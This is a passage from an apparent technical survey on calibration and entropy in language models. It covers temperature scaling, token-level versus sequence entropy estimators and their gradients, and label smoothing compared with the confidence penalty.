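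Berta and colleagues note that models pre-trained in a single pass over large datasets tend to be well calibrated, and the same reasoning suggests why. Every batch is new to the model when it computes the loss, so training pushes the loss and the entropy towards each other on unseen text. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends the finding from tokens to meanings. When a base model, which has had only pre-training, answers the same question many times, the frequency of its most common answer is a good guide to whether that answer is right. Fine-tuning often damages this calibration, as *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) found for models tuned to follow instructions.

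### Word endings, flat models and mixed errors

Near-zero entropy is correct at the end of many long words. After "chrysanthem", the next token is almost certainly "um". Suppose a model gives "um" a probability of 0.999 and one other token the rest. If "um" always follows, the loss is 0.001 nats and the entropy is 0.008 nats, so the model is slightly underconfident. Raising the temperature to 2 would cut the probability of "um" to 0.969 and make the loss about 30 times as large.

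If the model's top prediction is right at every held-out position, the loss keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero. Mattei and Loureiro warn that a perfect score usually means the held-out set is too small. Fitting a temperature to it would then make the model more overconfident.

High entropy doesn't guarantee good predictions either. A model that gives every token the same probability passes the test because its loss equals its entropy, and changing the temperature has no effect on its predictions. A model can even be overconfident when its distribution is fairly flat. In the earlier example "She is excellent at her role as a", suppose the true probabilities are 0.5 for "doctor", 0.3 for "lawyer" and 0.1 each for "reviewer" and "mother". A model that gives "mother" 0.5, "reviewer" 0.3 and the other two 0.1 each has an entropy of 1.17 nats, which is 84% of the maximum for four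 tokens. It is overconfident because its held-out loss is 2.03 nats, higher than its entropy.

An average can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a model always gives its preferred token a probability of 0.9 and one alternative 0.1. The preferred token is correct 80% of the time in half of all contexts and always correct in the other half. The average loss and the average entropy are both 0.325 nats, so the test does not detect the errors. The ECE is also zero, because predictions with a confidence of 0.9 are correct 90% of the time. Yet giving the preferred token a probability of 0.8 in the first half and 1 in the second would lower the average loss to 0.250 nats.

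Running the test separately on groups of contexts can expose such errors, as long as the grouping doesn't depend on which token came next. Grouping contexts by their frequency in the training text makes sense because the gap in the Forking experiments was concentrated in rare contexts, and an average over all contexts would understate any overconfidence in the rare ones.

### Better accuracy with worse probabilities

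Guo and colleagues drew wide attention to overconfidence in neural networks. They compared two image classifiers, a five-layer design from 1998 and a 110-layer design from 2016, on a dataset with 100 kinds of object. The older network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The newer network was much more accurate, but its average confidence was higher than its accuracy.

Guo and colleagues also followed a version of the 110-layer network through training. Its held-out loss and error rate both dropped when they reduced the learning rate after 250 passes. The held-out loss then rose again while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%. They concluded that the network "learns better classification accuracy at the expense of well-modeled probabilities". Soudry and colleagues saw the same divergence in their image classifier. It also appears in "hyperfitted" language models, which developers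 fine-tune on a small dataset until the training loss is close to zero.

Calibration errors were higher in deeper and wider networks, and in networks trained with less weight decay, a regulariser that shrinks the weights during training. Increasing weight decay kept improving calibration well beyond the amount that gave the best accuracy. Guo and colleagues suggested that a larger network can raise its confidence further once it classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, but they did not claim that depth, width or weight decay causes miscalibration.

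### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling was the most effective remedy in their comparison. It leaves the trained network unchanged and divides all logits by a single positive temperature, chosen to minimise loss on a held-out set. This preserves the order of the logits, so the top label and the error rate stay the same. The table shows some of their results on test data.

| Network and dataset | Error rate | ECE before | ECE after | Loss before (nats) | Loss after (nats) |
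|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, 100 kinds of object | 44.9% | 4.9% | 2.0% | 1.664 | 1.656 |
| 110 layers, 100 kinds of object | 27.8% | 16.5% | 1.3% | 1.498 | 1.044 |
| 161 layers, 1,000 kinds of object | 22.6% | 6.3% | 2.0% | 0.934 | 0.889 |
| 3 layers, news articles by topic | 20.1% | 8.0% | 4.1% | 0.795 | 0.739 |

Scaling the 110-layer network's outputs by a single temperature reduced its loss by 0.45 nats. Guo and colleagues found that the loss and the entropy matched after scaling, as the identity predicts. As training continued, the network's entropy before scaling fell steadily and the best temperature rose.

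More flexible corrections did no better. One method fitted a full matrix of weights to the logits, but it overfitted the held-out set and raised the 110-layer network's ECE to 25.5%. Another allowed a different scale for each label, but the fitted scales were nearly identical. Most of the miscalibration in these classifiers therefore came from distributions that were uniformly too sharp. This may not hold for language models, which choose among tens of thousands of tokens in very different contexts.

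A fitted temperature would completely correct a model whose only fault was excess sharpness. Berta and colleagues describe a simple case of this, in which a linear classifier separates two classes whose features follow normal distributions. The direction of its weight vector determines how well it tells the classes apart, and the vector's length determines its confidence. If the direction is right, the probabilities can be wrong only because the length is wrong, and a temperature corrects the length exactly.

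### What a temperature cannot repair

Temperature scaling cannot change the ranking of tokens. In the "mother" example, it can lower the loss from 2.03 to 1.39 nats at best, by making all four tokens equally probable. Swapping the probabilities into the right order would lower it to 1.17. The same restriction gives temperature scaling its main advantage, which is that it never changes the top prediction. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other linear adjustment of the logits has this property.

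A single temperature cannot correct errors that differ by context. If a model is overconfident after rare phrases but rightly certain about word endings, raising the temperature improves its predictions after the phrases and worsens its predictions of the endings. Mattei and Loureiro mention methods in which a second network chooses a temperature for each input. That network has to learn which contexts need a flatter distribution, and changing the temperature still doesn't change how the model ranks the candidate tokens.

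Berta and colleagues separate these faults by splitting a model's loss into calibration error and refinement error. Calibration error is the loss that would disappear if each distribution the model outputs were replaced with the actual frequencies of the outcomes that follow it. Refinement error is the loss that would remain, and it measures how well the model distinguishes between cases. In the example where the model always gives 0.9, all the avoidable loss is refinement error, because the model gives identical outputs in two situations that require different ones. In the "mother" example, the avoidable loss is calibration error, but no temperature can fully remove it.

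Refinement error and calibration error are often lowest at different points in training. Berta and colleagues tracked an image classifier and found that the training pass with the lowest held-out loss minimised neither error. They therefore selected the pass with the lowest held-out loss after temperature scaling. In experiments with two kinds of image classifier on three datasets, this generally gave a lower final loss than selecting by ordinary held-out loss and scaling afterwards. A network can thus still be learning to tell cases apart while its held-out loss rises.

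If an entropy regulariser lowers held-out loss only by flattening the outputs, a temperature fitted after training could achieve the same gain without changing the training. A fair comparison therefore applies temperature scaling to both the regularised model and the unregularised one. Berta and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which changes to the training loss improved calibration before this kind of correction but not after it.

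### Similar loss with different entropy

An experiment with small language models changed entropy without much effect on held-out loss. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (King, Fedorenko and Hosseini, 2026) studies the path that a model's internal vectors trace as it processes a text, and measures curvature as the angle between successive steps. In two existing models, a straighter path in the middle layers correlated with lower next-token entropy, but the correlation peaked at only about 0.15.

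They then trained 12-layer GPT-2-style models from scratch on 100 million tokens from books and Wikipedia. One group had an extra term in its loss that penalised curvature in layers 7 and 8, another had a term that rewarded it, and a third trained normally. Each group had three models with different random seeds, and training stopped at the lowest validation loss.

All three groups reached similar validation losses. Compared with the normally trained models, models with straighter paths had lower token-level entropy on all three evaluation datasets, and models with more curved paths had higher entropy on two of the three. The differences were small, and King and colleagues measured them only on sentences where both extra terms had changed the curvature in the intended direction, so the average effect on ordinary text might be smaller.

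King and colleagues suggest that the cross-entropy loss mainly constrains the probability of the correct token, which leaves some freedom in how the model spreads the rest. That is true at a single position, where a model that gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 nats whether the other half goes to one token or to a hundred. Across many positions the model has less freedom, because the tokens that share the remainder at one position are sometimes the correct ones at others.

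The slope test gives another reason why a small difference in entropy is a poor predictor of which model will do better on new text. Near the best temperature, the loss curve is almost flat, but entropy still changes steadily with b. Suppose the toy model's probabilities for "So long and thanks for" are exactly right. Sharpening them with b = 1.1 lowers the entropy by 0.029 nats but raises the expected loss by only 0.0014. A well-calibrated model can therefore become slightly sharper or flatter with almost no change in held-out loss.

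The loss isn't a substitute for entropy either. If two models have the same held-out loss but different entropy on the same contexts, at most one can have a loss equal to its entropy, so at least one is overconfident or underconfident on balance. The curvature experiment doesn't show which, because its reported losses and entropies come from different sets of text. King and colleagues leave the effect on calibration open. A fall in entropy indicates growing overconfidence only if the held-out loss on the same contexts falls by less.

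## How token-level entropy approximates the entropy of whole sequences

The slope test uses token-level entropy, which measures the spread of the next-token distribution at one position. The argument against peaked distributions also concerns sequence entropy, the spread of the model's distribution over complete texts. The formula is the same, except that the sum runs over every possible text y:

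H(q) = −Σ q(y) log q(y)

This sum is easy to compute for a tiny model. Suppose a model writes texts of two tokens, starting with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time. The second token is certain after A, while four tokens are equally likely after B. There are five possible texts, one with a probability of 0.9 and four with 0.025 each, so the sequence entropy is 0.464 nats.

### Why the sum is out of reach

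The entropy of whole sequences is a sum over every possible sequence, and calculating it by brute force is already infeasible at twenty tokens. At 256 tokens, GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 allows about 3 × 10¹²⁰³ sequences, each with its own probability. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) points out that dynamic programming can calculate such sums exactly for probabilistic finite-state automata. In these simpler models, the future of a text depends only on which of a limited number of states the model has reached, so all prefixes that lead to the same state can share one calculation. A transformer conditions on the whole prefix, so its prefixes can't be grouped in this way.

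Adding up only the most probable texts doesn't work either. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) illustrates this with a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. In twenty flips, the most probable sequence is all heads, but its probability is only 0.08%. Each sequence with 13, 14 or 15 heads is less probable, but there are 131,784 of them, with a total probability of 53%. The entropy of the twenty flips is 12.2 nats, while the negative log-probability of the all-heads sequence is 7.1 nats.

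A language model with an entropy of 1.1 nats per token (a normalised entropy of about 0.1) spreads most of its probability over roughly 10¹²² different 256-token texts.

### From whole texts to single tokens

The probability of a text is a product of next-token probabilities, so its negative log-probability is a sum:

−log q(y) = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | y₍<t₎)

Here y₍<t₎ is the prefix, meaning all the tokens before position t. Sequence entropy is the average of this sum over texts that the model generates. For any given prefix, the average of −log q(yₜ | y₍<t₎) over the possible next tokens is the entropy of the next-token distribution, Hₜ. This gives the chain rule for entropy:

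H(q) = E[Σₜ Hₜ], with y drawn from q

In the example, the first position contributes 0.325 nats. The second contributes nothing after A, and log 4 = 1.386 nats after B. Since the model produces B 10% of the time, the total is 0.325 + 0.1 × 1.386 = 0.464 nats, which matches the direct sum. The chain rule is exact, but the sum must cover every position, including the one where the text ends, and the prefixes must be drawn from the model itself.

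The chain rule suggests estimating sequence entropy by sampling a text from the model and adding up the next-token entropies along it. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models*, prove that this token-level estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible samples equals the sequence entropy. Texts vary in length and have no maximum, which complicates the proof.

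Their proof first writes the total as an infinite sum over positions, with each term multiplied by 1 if the text reaches that position and by 0 if it has already ended. Because the prefix alone determines this factor, they can hold the prefix fixed in each term, average over the next token and replace the negative log-probability with Hₜ. They then swap the infinite sum and the expectation back, which the monotone convergence theorem allows because no term is negative. The proof assumes only that the sequence entropy is finite.

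### Estimating entropy from samples

The older alternative is to sample texts and average their negative log-probabilities. This plain Monte Carlo estimator is also unbiased, but it is usually noisier. The table compares the two on a single sample from the example.

| Sampled text | Probability | Negative log-probability (nats) | Sum of token-level entropies (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with A | 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.325 |
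| Starts with B | 0.1 | 3.689 | 1.711 |
| Average | | 0.464 | 0.464 |
| Standard deviation | | 1.075 | 0.416 |

The plain estimator needs about 6.7 times as many samples as the token-level estimator to reach the same precision, because its value depends on which token the model happened to draw at each position. The token-level estimator averages over all the tokens the model could have drawn there, so its only noise comes from which prefixes the model samples.

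Rao–Blackwellisation replaces a random quantity with its average, given some known information. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, used it at each token position to estimate the KL divergence between a fine-tuned GPT-2 and the model it started from. With one sample per prompt, the standard deviation of their overall estimate fell from 0.16 to 0.11. This adds little computation because the model already calculates the full next-token distribution to sample from it.

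Amini and colleagues also claimed to prove that the position-by-position estimator never has a higher variance than the plain estimator. Re and colleagues refuted this with a counterexample. The underlying theorem applies to each position separately, but the average at each position holds a different prefix fixed, which can change how the terms vary together.

Their counterexample uses the KL divergence, but one for entropy is just as simple. Suppose a model starts with A a third of the time and with B two-thirds of the time, the second token is certain after A, and two tokens are equally likely after B. All three possible texts have a probability of one third, so the plain estimator always gives the exact entropy, log 3, or 1.099 nats. The token-level estimator gives 0.637 nats for texts that start with A and 1.330 for those that start with B. A is more surprising than B but leaves less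 uncertainty about the second token, and these two effects cancel in the plain estimator. The token-level estimator averages over the first token, which removes the difference in surprise but keeps the difference in later uncertainty.

Such cases seem to be rare in practice. Re and colleagues compared the estimators in eight test configurations, each with 512 prompts. For entropy, the token-level estimator had lower variance on all but ten prompts (99.8%). The median ratio of the two variances was 0.633, so about 630 samples with the token-level estimator gave the same precision as 1,000 with the other. Mixing the two estimators, with a weight fitted to the data, barely improved on this.

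### Prefixes from the training text

Regularisers for language models normally use neither estimator. During training on existing text, the model predicts each token from the true preceding tokens, so next-token distributions are available for every prefix in the training text without extra computation. Meister and colleagues add their regularisation terms at these positions. The result is a sum of token-level entropies over prefixes that come from the data instead of from the model.

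If A and B start equally many training texts in the example, the training-time figure is 0.325 + 0.5 × 1.386 = 1.018 nats. This is more than twice the sequence entropy, because the data contain the uncertain prefix five times as often as the model produces it. If only 1% of training texts started with B, the figure would be 0.339 nats, which is below the sequence entropy.

The two figures would be equal if the model generated prefixes with the same frequencies as the data. Training on cross-entropy loss pushes the model towards matching these frequencies, but entropy tends to rise as a model continues its own text, as it did for GPT-2. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* reports no such rise on human text. When models generated encyclopedia articles and stories, entropy rose at similar rates in larger and smaller models, so using a larger model does not remove the discrepancy.

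A good loss guarantees surprisingly little about a model's own texts. Ahmed and Singh restate a bound by Braverman and colleagues for a model whose loss is within ε nats per token of the lowest possible. Over T tokens, the gap between the model's loss on real text and the entropy of its own text is at most:

√(2ε(T + 1)) × (T log V + log(1/ε))

With an ε of 0.001, GPT-2's vocabulary and a sequence of 256 tokens, the bound allows a gap of 1,992 nats, while the largest possible entropy is 2,771 nats. The gaps in real models are far smaller than this worst case, but the bound cannot justify treating the two entropies as interchangeable.

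Overfitting also makes token-level entropy on training text a less reliable guide to sequence entropy, because the model fits training prefixes best. A model that has memorised a passage can have near-zero entropy at every position in it but high entropy as soon as a sampled token departs from it. Low entropy on training text therefore does not imply that the model's own output varies little.

Meister and colleagues regularise on prefixes from the training corpus, but they report entropies averaged over a third source of prefixes, those produced by beam search. Beam search looks for the most probable output, which in the example starts with A, so it would never reach the uncertain position after B.

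| Source of prefixes | Share starting with B | Sum of token-level entropies (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Random samples from the model | 10% | 0.464 |
| Training text | 50% | 1.018 |
| Most probable output | 0% | 0.325 |

Their measure is suited to comparing translation systems that all use beam search, since it describes the model's confidence along the path the decoder takes. It does not measure how varied the translations would be under random sampling.

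### The missing part of the gradient

An entropy regulariser affects the model only through the gradient of its entropy term, so a poor estimate of sequence entropy could still do its job if its gradient pointed the right way. In the example, let b be the probability of B and keep everything after the first token fixed. The sequence entropy is:

H(b) = −b log b − (1 − b) log(1 − b) + b log 4

Its derivative is:

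dH/db = log((1 − b)/b) + log 4

At b = 0.1, this is 2.20 + 1.39 = 3.58. The first term comes from making the choice between A and B more even, and the second from reaching the uncertain position more often. The derivative of the training-time figure has only the first term, 2.20, because changing b changes what the model would write but not how many training texts start with B.

The token-level gradient can be wrong in direction as well as size. Sequence entropy is highest at b = 0.8, where all five texts are equally probable, but the token-level entropy computed during training is highest at b = 0.5. Between these values, the full gradient raises the probability of B, while the token-level gradient lowers it.

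Huang and colleagues derive both parts for any model that generates text token by token. With texts drawn from the model, the gradient is:

∇H(q) = E[Σₜ ∇Hₜ] + E[(Σₜ Hₜ) × ∇log q(y)]

The first term holds the sampled text fixed and changes the next-token distributions along it. The second is a policy-gradient term, as in reinforcement learning. It treats a text's total entropy as a reward and makes high-entropy texts more probable, which steers the model towards prefixes whose continuations are uncertain. Ordinary token-level regularisation omits the second term and averages the first over the wrong prefixes.

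*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, by Tang and Munos (2025), describes the same omission in penalties that keep a model close to a reference model. The KL divergence between two models over whole texts is also an expected sum of token-level divergences. Popular open-source training code takes the gradient of each one separately, which ignores how a token affects the divergences at later positions. Tang and Munos found that the penalty kept the model closer to the reference model when the gradient included these effects.

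They also show that a token need not receive credit for anything before it, because those terms average to zero. Applied to entropy, this simplifies the second term to:

E[Σₜ (Hₜ₊₁ + Hₜ₊₂ + …) × ∇log q(yₜ | y₍<t₎)]

Each token therefore gets credit only for the entropy that follows it. This leaves the average gradient unchanged but removes a source of noise.

Another mistake is to put the negative log-probability of a sampled text in the loss and differentiate it directly, which removes the regularisation altogether. This quantity is an unbiased estimate of entropy, but its expected gradient is zero because the probabilities of all texts always sum to 1, so it adds only random noise to training. The correct gradient multiplies the negative log-probability, treated as a fixed number, by the gradient of log q(y). In a small experiment by Tang and Munos, the equivalent mistake made the KL divergence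 drift upwards when it should have fallen.

Two ways of raising the temperature differ in a similar way. At a temperature of 2, flattening each next-token distribution raises the probability of B from 0.10 to 0.25. Flattening the distribution over the five complete texts instead raises it to 0.40, because this method takes into account what can follow the first token, and B leads to four of the five texts.

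Ahmed and Singh built a decoding method on this idea. They multiply each candidate token's probability by exp(−αF), where F is the estimated entropy of the next few tokens if the model chooses that candidate. They choose α to minimise loss on reference text, and depending on its value, the method favours either more or less uncertain continuations. Looking only four tokens ahead brought the entropy of the generated text close to its target. On a sample of school mathematics problems, the method scored 85.4%, compared with 79.3% for greedy decoding and 75.6% for the best of the other sampling methods. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 82 problems, which would make the lead over greedy decoding five problems.

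### A speech-recognition test of both parts

Huang and colleagues tested the full gradient on Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, which writes transcripts token by token. They used the gradient to minimise entropy. For each recording, they took ten training steps on a small set of the model's parameters, transcribed the recording and reset the parameters. The table gives the average percentage of word errors for recordings with added noise, recordings of non-native English speakers and recordings in seven other languages.

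| Method | Noise | Accents | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 22.53 | 19.35 | 24.58 |
| First term only, one greedy transcript | 21.91 | 18.77 | 24.08 |
| Full gradient from log-probabilities, 16 samples | 21.34 | 17.68 | 24.17 |
| Full gradient from token-level entropies, 16 samples | 20.77 | 17.05 | 24.07 |
| Same loss, 16 beam-search transcripts | 19.15 | 16.21 | 22.63 |

The full gradient did clearly better on noise and accents but not on other languages. This comparison also changes the number of transcripts and how the model generates them, so it cannot isolate the effect of the missing term. A second experiment isolated that effect on three kinds of recording by giving each version of the loss the same number of samples. With four or more samples, the full gradient and the policy-gradient term alone both consistently beat the first term alone, and the full gradient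 was generally the best of the three.

With only one sample, the order reversed because the policy-gradient term became unstable, and the first term alone gave fewer errors. The number of samples also had almost no effect on the first term alone. Leaving out the policy-gradient term therefore has a practical advantage, since the bias this introduces may do less harm than the noise it avoids. Ordinary training text contains only one continuation of each long prefix and no samples from the model, so including the term would require generating several texts for every prompt.

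The beam-search results also suggest that an unbiased gradient should not be the only goal. Restricting the calculation to the 16 most probable transcripts biases the gradient, but this version made the fewest errors in all three groups. Huang and colleagues attribute the gain to the higher quality of those transcripts. Transcription has one correct answer, so the same method may not help a model that needs to keep several good continuations available.

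Noise in the gradient matters for other regularisers too. Amini and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, with a KL penalty to keep it close to the original model. They repeated the training five times with each estimator of the penalty's gradient. With the plain estimator, reward and KL divergence varied widely between runs, while the position-by-position estimator gave consistently high rewards at a moderate divergence. Both estimators included the effect of each token on later ones, so the difference came from noise alone.

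### Dividing by length

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own samples, so it can avoid measuring entropy on prefixes from another source. However, its entropy terms often divide by response length. *SCOPE-RL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an objective for reasoning models that averages token-level entropies within each response and then across responses. This gives an entropy per token, which need not rise and fall with sequence entropy.

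Suppose A in the running example leads to nine certain tokens instead of one. The sequence entropy is still 0.464 nats because the extra tokens add no new possibilities, but the average of the per-response figures falls from 0.232 to 0.115 nats per token. Dividing the expected total entropy by the expected number of tokens instead gives 0.050 nats per token. A comparison of two models by entropy per token can therefore reflect how much predictable text they write as well as how many real alternatives they have.

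The choice of average also affects training. Averaging each response separately gives a position in a 100-token response ten times the weight of one in a 1,000-token response. Huang and colleagues instead divide by the total number of tokens in all the samples for a recording, which gives every position equal weight.

If the gradient includes the policy-gradient term, a model can raise the undivided sum of token entropies by writing longer texts, since every uncertain position adds to it. Dividing by length removes this incentive but rewards the model for avoiding predictable tokens, which lower the average even where they are necessary.

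### Which entropy to use

For predictions on new text, token-level entropy is the right quantity in itself. Held-out loss and the slope test both use prefixes that people wrote, not text the model generates. A regulariser that acts on human-written prefixes therefore uses the right kind of prefix, although only those in the training text. If the fault is that individual next-token distributions are too sharp, the first term of the gradient addresses it directly, without sampling.

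The source of the prefixes and the length of the text both affect how token-level entropy relates to the variety of a model's output. An average of 0.05 nats per token is low, but over 1,000 tokens of the model's own text it adds up to 50 nats, the entropy of a uniform choice among about 5 × 10²¹ texts. Those texts could all reach the same answer in different words, so sequence entropy does not measure how many different answers the model gives. Pass@N depends on the answers, so neither entropy measure can replace sampling several responses and checking them.

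## Label smoothing, the confidence penalty and the family that joins them

Label smoothing and the confidence penalty, the two standard entropy regularisers, both add a multiple of a KL divergence to the cross-entropy loss at each position of the training text. The divergence is between the next-token distribution q and the uniform distribution u, which gives each of the V tokens in the vocabulary a probability of 1/V. Label smoothing adds KL(u‖q) and the confidence penalty adds KL(q‖u). KL divergence is not symmetric, so the two regularisers treat very improbable tokens differently.

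### Label smoothing

Ordinary training uses a one-hot target. Label smoothing takes a share ε of that target's probability and spreads it evenly over the vocabulary. If y is the observed token, the new target t is:

t(y) = 1 − ε + ε/V

t(i) = ε/V for every other token i

Replacing each observed token with a random one from the vocabulary, with probability ε, would give the same gradient on average. The cross-entropy between t and q splits into two parts and a constant:

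loss = −(1 − ε) log q(y) + ε × KL(u‖q) + constant

Dividing by 1 − ε gives the ordinary loss plus β × KL(u‖q), with β = ε/(1 − ε), so smoothing of 0.1 corresponds to a weight of 0.11. Pereyra and colleagues correctly write that label smoothing adds the divergence, but their formula subtracts it. With the minus sign, the loss would have no lower limit, because pushing some token's probability towards zero could reduce it indefinitely.

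The gradient on each logit is q(i) − t(i), the predicted probability minus the target, as in ordinary training. An update therefore lowers an unseen token's logit when its probability is above ε/V, and raises it when the probability is below ε/V. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and smoothing of 0.1, if only one token is seen in a context, its probability ends up at about 0.90. Every other token gets 0.000002, and the observed token's logit is about 13.0 higher than theirs.

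Peters and Martins (2021), in *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space*, write the smoothed loss in a simpler form:

smoothed loss = −log q(y) + ε × (z_y − z̄)

Here z̄ is the average of all the logits. As the observed token's logit rises, the ordinary loss falls at a rate of 1 − q(y) and the penalty rises at a rate of almost exactly ε. These rates are equal when q(y) is about 1 − ε. In their study of label smoothing, Huang and colleagues prove that KL(u‖q) differs from the average distance between the logits and the highest logit by at most log V. Label smoothing therefore works as a soft constraint that pulls all the logits together.

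### The confidence penalty

The confidence penalty subtracts a multiple of the entropy from the loss:

loss = −log q(y) − β × H(q)

This matches the KL divergence description because KL(q‖u) = log V − H(q), and the constant log V doesn't affect training. Proposition 2 of Meister and colleagues omits the minus sign and equates the gradient of this divergence with that of the entropy, but their appendix has the correct sign.

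Pereyra and colleagues give the gradient of the entropy with respect to a logit, which makes the gradient of the whole loss:

q(i) − 1[i = y] + β × q(i) × (log q(i) + H(q))

The term 1[i = y] is 1 for the observed token and 0 for the others. The entropy term lowers the logits of tokens whose negative log-probability is below the average, H(q), and raises the logits of tokens above it. Each change is proportional to the token's probability.

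If only one token follows a context, the best solution spreads the remaining probability evenly over the others. Setting the gradient to zero then gives a gap between the observed logit and the rest of:

gap = 1/(β × q(y))

The table shows where training on a single observed token stops with a vocabulary of 50,000.

| Regulariser | Probability of the observed token | Logit gap | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
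| None | Approaches 1 | Grows without limit | Approaches 0 |
| Label smoothing of 0.1 | 0.90 | 13.0 | 1.41 |
| Confidence penalty of 0.1 | 0.81 | 12.3 | 2.50 |

Label smoothing and the confidence penalty aren't equally strong at the same coefficient, and the difference depends on vocabulary size. With two tokens, label smoothing of 0.1 limits the correct token's probability to 0.95, while a confidence penalty of 0.1 lets it reach 0.99995. Matching the 0.95 limit would take a penalty of about 0.36. The confidence penalty is much stronger when the vocabulary is large, because moving a little probability onto 49,999 other tokens adds far more entropy than moving it onto one.

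### When a limit on confidence helps

Suppose again that a context occurs once in training, followed by C, and that D is the only alternative. With smoothing of 0.1, the model stops at a probability of 0.95 for C. If C and D are really equally likely, the held-out loss is 1.52 nats. That is more than twice the ideal 0.69, but without smoothing the loss would keep growing. If C always follows, the smoothed model's loss is 0.05 nats instead of the ideal zero. The smoothed model has a lower held-out loss than an unregularised model that has reached 0.99 if D follows more than 2.5% of the time.

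For a context with several observed continuations, the prediction that minimises the label-smoothed loss is (1 − ε)p + εu, where p is the distribution of continuations in the training data, u is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary and ε is the smoothing weight. With ε = 0.1, this prediction's unsmoothed loss is at most 0.105 nats per position higher than that of a model that reproduces p exactly. Its loss on a single token can still reach log(V/ε), where V is the vocabulary size, but cannot exceed it. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this limit is 13.1 nats.

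That protection is weak. If C and D are equally likely but the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, D receives a probability of only 0.000002 and the average loss is 6.6 nats. In the Forking experiments, which used a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, the average loss on novel continuations reached 9.0 nats. Smoothing of 0.1 would have guaranteed only that a fully fitted model's loss stayed below 11.3 nats. If label smoothing helps much in a large-vocabulary model, it probably does so by changing what the network learns, since the minimum probability it guarantees is so low.

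An early speech-recognition experiment suggests that label smoothing can change how a model ranks its outputs as well as their probabilities. Chorowski and Jaitly (2016), in *Towards better decoding and language model integration in sequence to sequence models*, trained a network to write transcripts one character at a time. Raising the temperature of the unsmoothed network improved beam search but left greedy decoding unchanged, as it always does, because temperature doesn't alter the ranking of characters. Training with a form of label smoothing lowered the word error rate of greedy decoding by nearly three percentage points, so it had changed that ranking.

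Chorowski and Jaitly suggest that this happens because the ordinary gradient approaches zero once the network is confident, leaving little training signal for its earlier layers. This can only partly explain the effect, since the smoothed gradient also reaches zero when the prediction matches the smoothed target.

### Generalised entropy regularisation

Meister and colleagues place both regularisers in one family, with a parameter α between 0 and 1. The family uses the skew-Jensen divergence, which compares the entropy of a mixture with the entropies of its ingredients:

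J_α(u‖q) = [H(m) − (1 − α)H(u) − αH(q)] / [α(1 − α)]

m = (1 − α)u + αq

The entropy of a mixture is at least the weighted average of the entropies of its parts, so the divergence is never negative. It is zero only when q is uniform. The training loss is the ordinary cross-entropy plus β × J_α(u‖q), where α sets the type of penalty and β sets its strength.

Rewriting the divergence in terms of KL divergences makes its limits easier to see:

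J_α(u‖q) = KL(u‖m)/α + KL(q‖m)/(1 − α)

As α approaches 0, m approaches u. The first term vanishes because KL(u‖m) shrinks with the square of α, and the second term becomes KL(q‖u), which is the confidence penalty. As α approaches 1, m approaches q and the expression becomes KL(u‖q), which is label smoothing. At α = 1/2, the expression is four times the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of the difference between two distributions.

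The penalty doesn't always rise or fall steadily with α. One example that Meister and colleagues use is a distribution over three tokens with probabilities of 0.15, 0.15 and 0.70. Its penalty is 0.280 nats for the confidence penalty, 0.276 at α = 1/2 and 0.285 for label smoothing. Meister and colleagues prove that J_α never exceeds KL(u‖q) + KL(q‖u).

The differences are much larger for very peaked distributions. With one observed token, a vocabulary of 50,000 and a weight of 0.1, training with α = 1/2 stops when the observed token has a probability of 0.993 and a logit gap of 15.8. This is much less restrictive than either end of the family. The penalty at α = 1/2 cannot exceed 2.77 nats, however peaked the distribution is, while the confidence penalty can reach 10.8 nats and the label smoothing penalty has no maximum.

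### Zero probabilities and sparsity

Meister and colleagues prove that label smoothing is the only member of the family that gives an infinite penalty to a distribution that assigns any token zero probability. The divergence KL(u‖q) includes a −log q(i) term for every token, so a single zero makes it infinite. For α between 0 and 1, the mixture m gives every token at least (1 − α)/V, which keeps both KL terms finite. The confidence penalty uses q(i) log q(i), which tends to zero as q(i) does.

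They regard the infinite penalty as a defect, because a model of language should be able to rule out ungrammatical continuations. But a finite penalty doesn't imply that the best solution contains zeros. For every α below 1, the penalty becomes infinitely steep as a token's probability approaches zero, so giving the token a tiny probability rather than zero always lowers the loss. Softmax can't output an exact zero in any case, so the practical difference is how small the probabilities become.

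Label smoothing and the confidence penalty behave differently because their gradients differ for very unlikely tokens. Suppose a token's probability has fallen to one in ten billion in a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 and an entropy of 2.5 nats. Label smoothing of 0.1 raises the token's logit by 0.000002 per unit gradient step, whatever the token's probability. A confidence penalty of 0.1 raises it by about 10,000 times less, because its effect is proportional to that probability.

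To measure the effect, Meister and colleagues compared trained translation models with nearly identical entropy.

| Regulariser | Tokens with probability below e⁻¹⁰ (0.000045) | Tokens with probability below e⁻¹⁵ (0.0000003) |
|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | 38% | 0.0% |
| Confidence penalty | 54% | 0.7% |

The 0.0% is expected from the smoothed target, because with smoothing of 0.1 its minimum probability, ε/V, falls below e⁻¹⁵ only if the vocabulary has more than about 327,000 tokens. The confidence penalty produced more near-zero probabilities, but very few of them were below the lower threshold.

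Softmax cannot return exact zeros, so Peters and Martins replaced it with entmax, which can. They could not add KL(u‖q), because it is infinite when any token has zero probability. Instead, they mixed the target with a uniform distribution and used the loss function that matches entmax. Across six translation tasks, the unsmoothed entmax models gave a nonzero probability to about 0.1% of the vocabulary on average. Smoothing of 0.1 raised this to between 0.8% and 8.7%, so the smoothed models still gave zero probability to more than 90% of the vocabulary on average.

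### Penalising only low entropy

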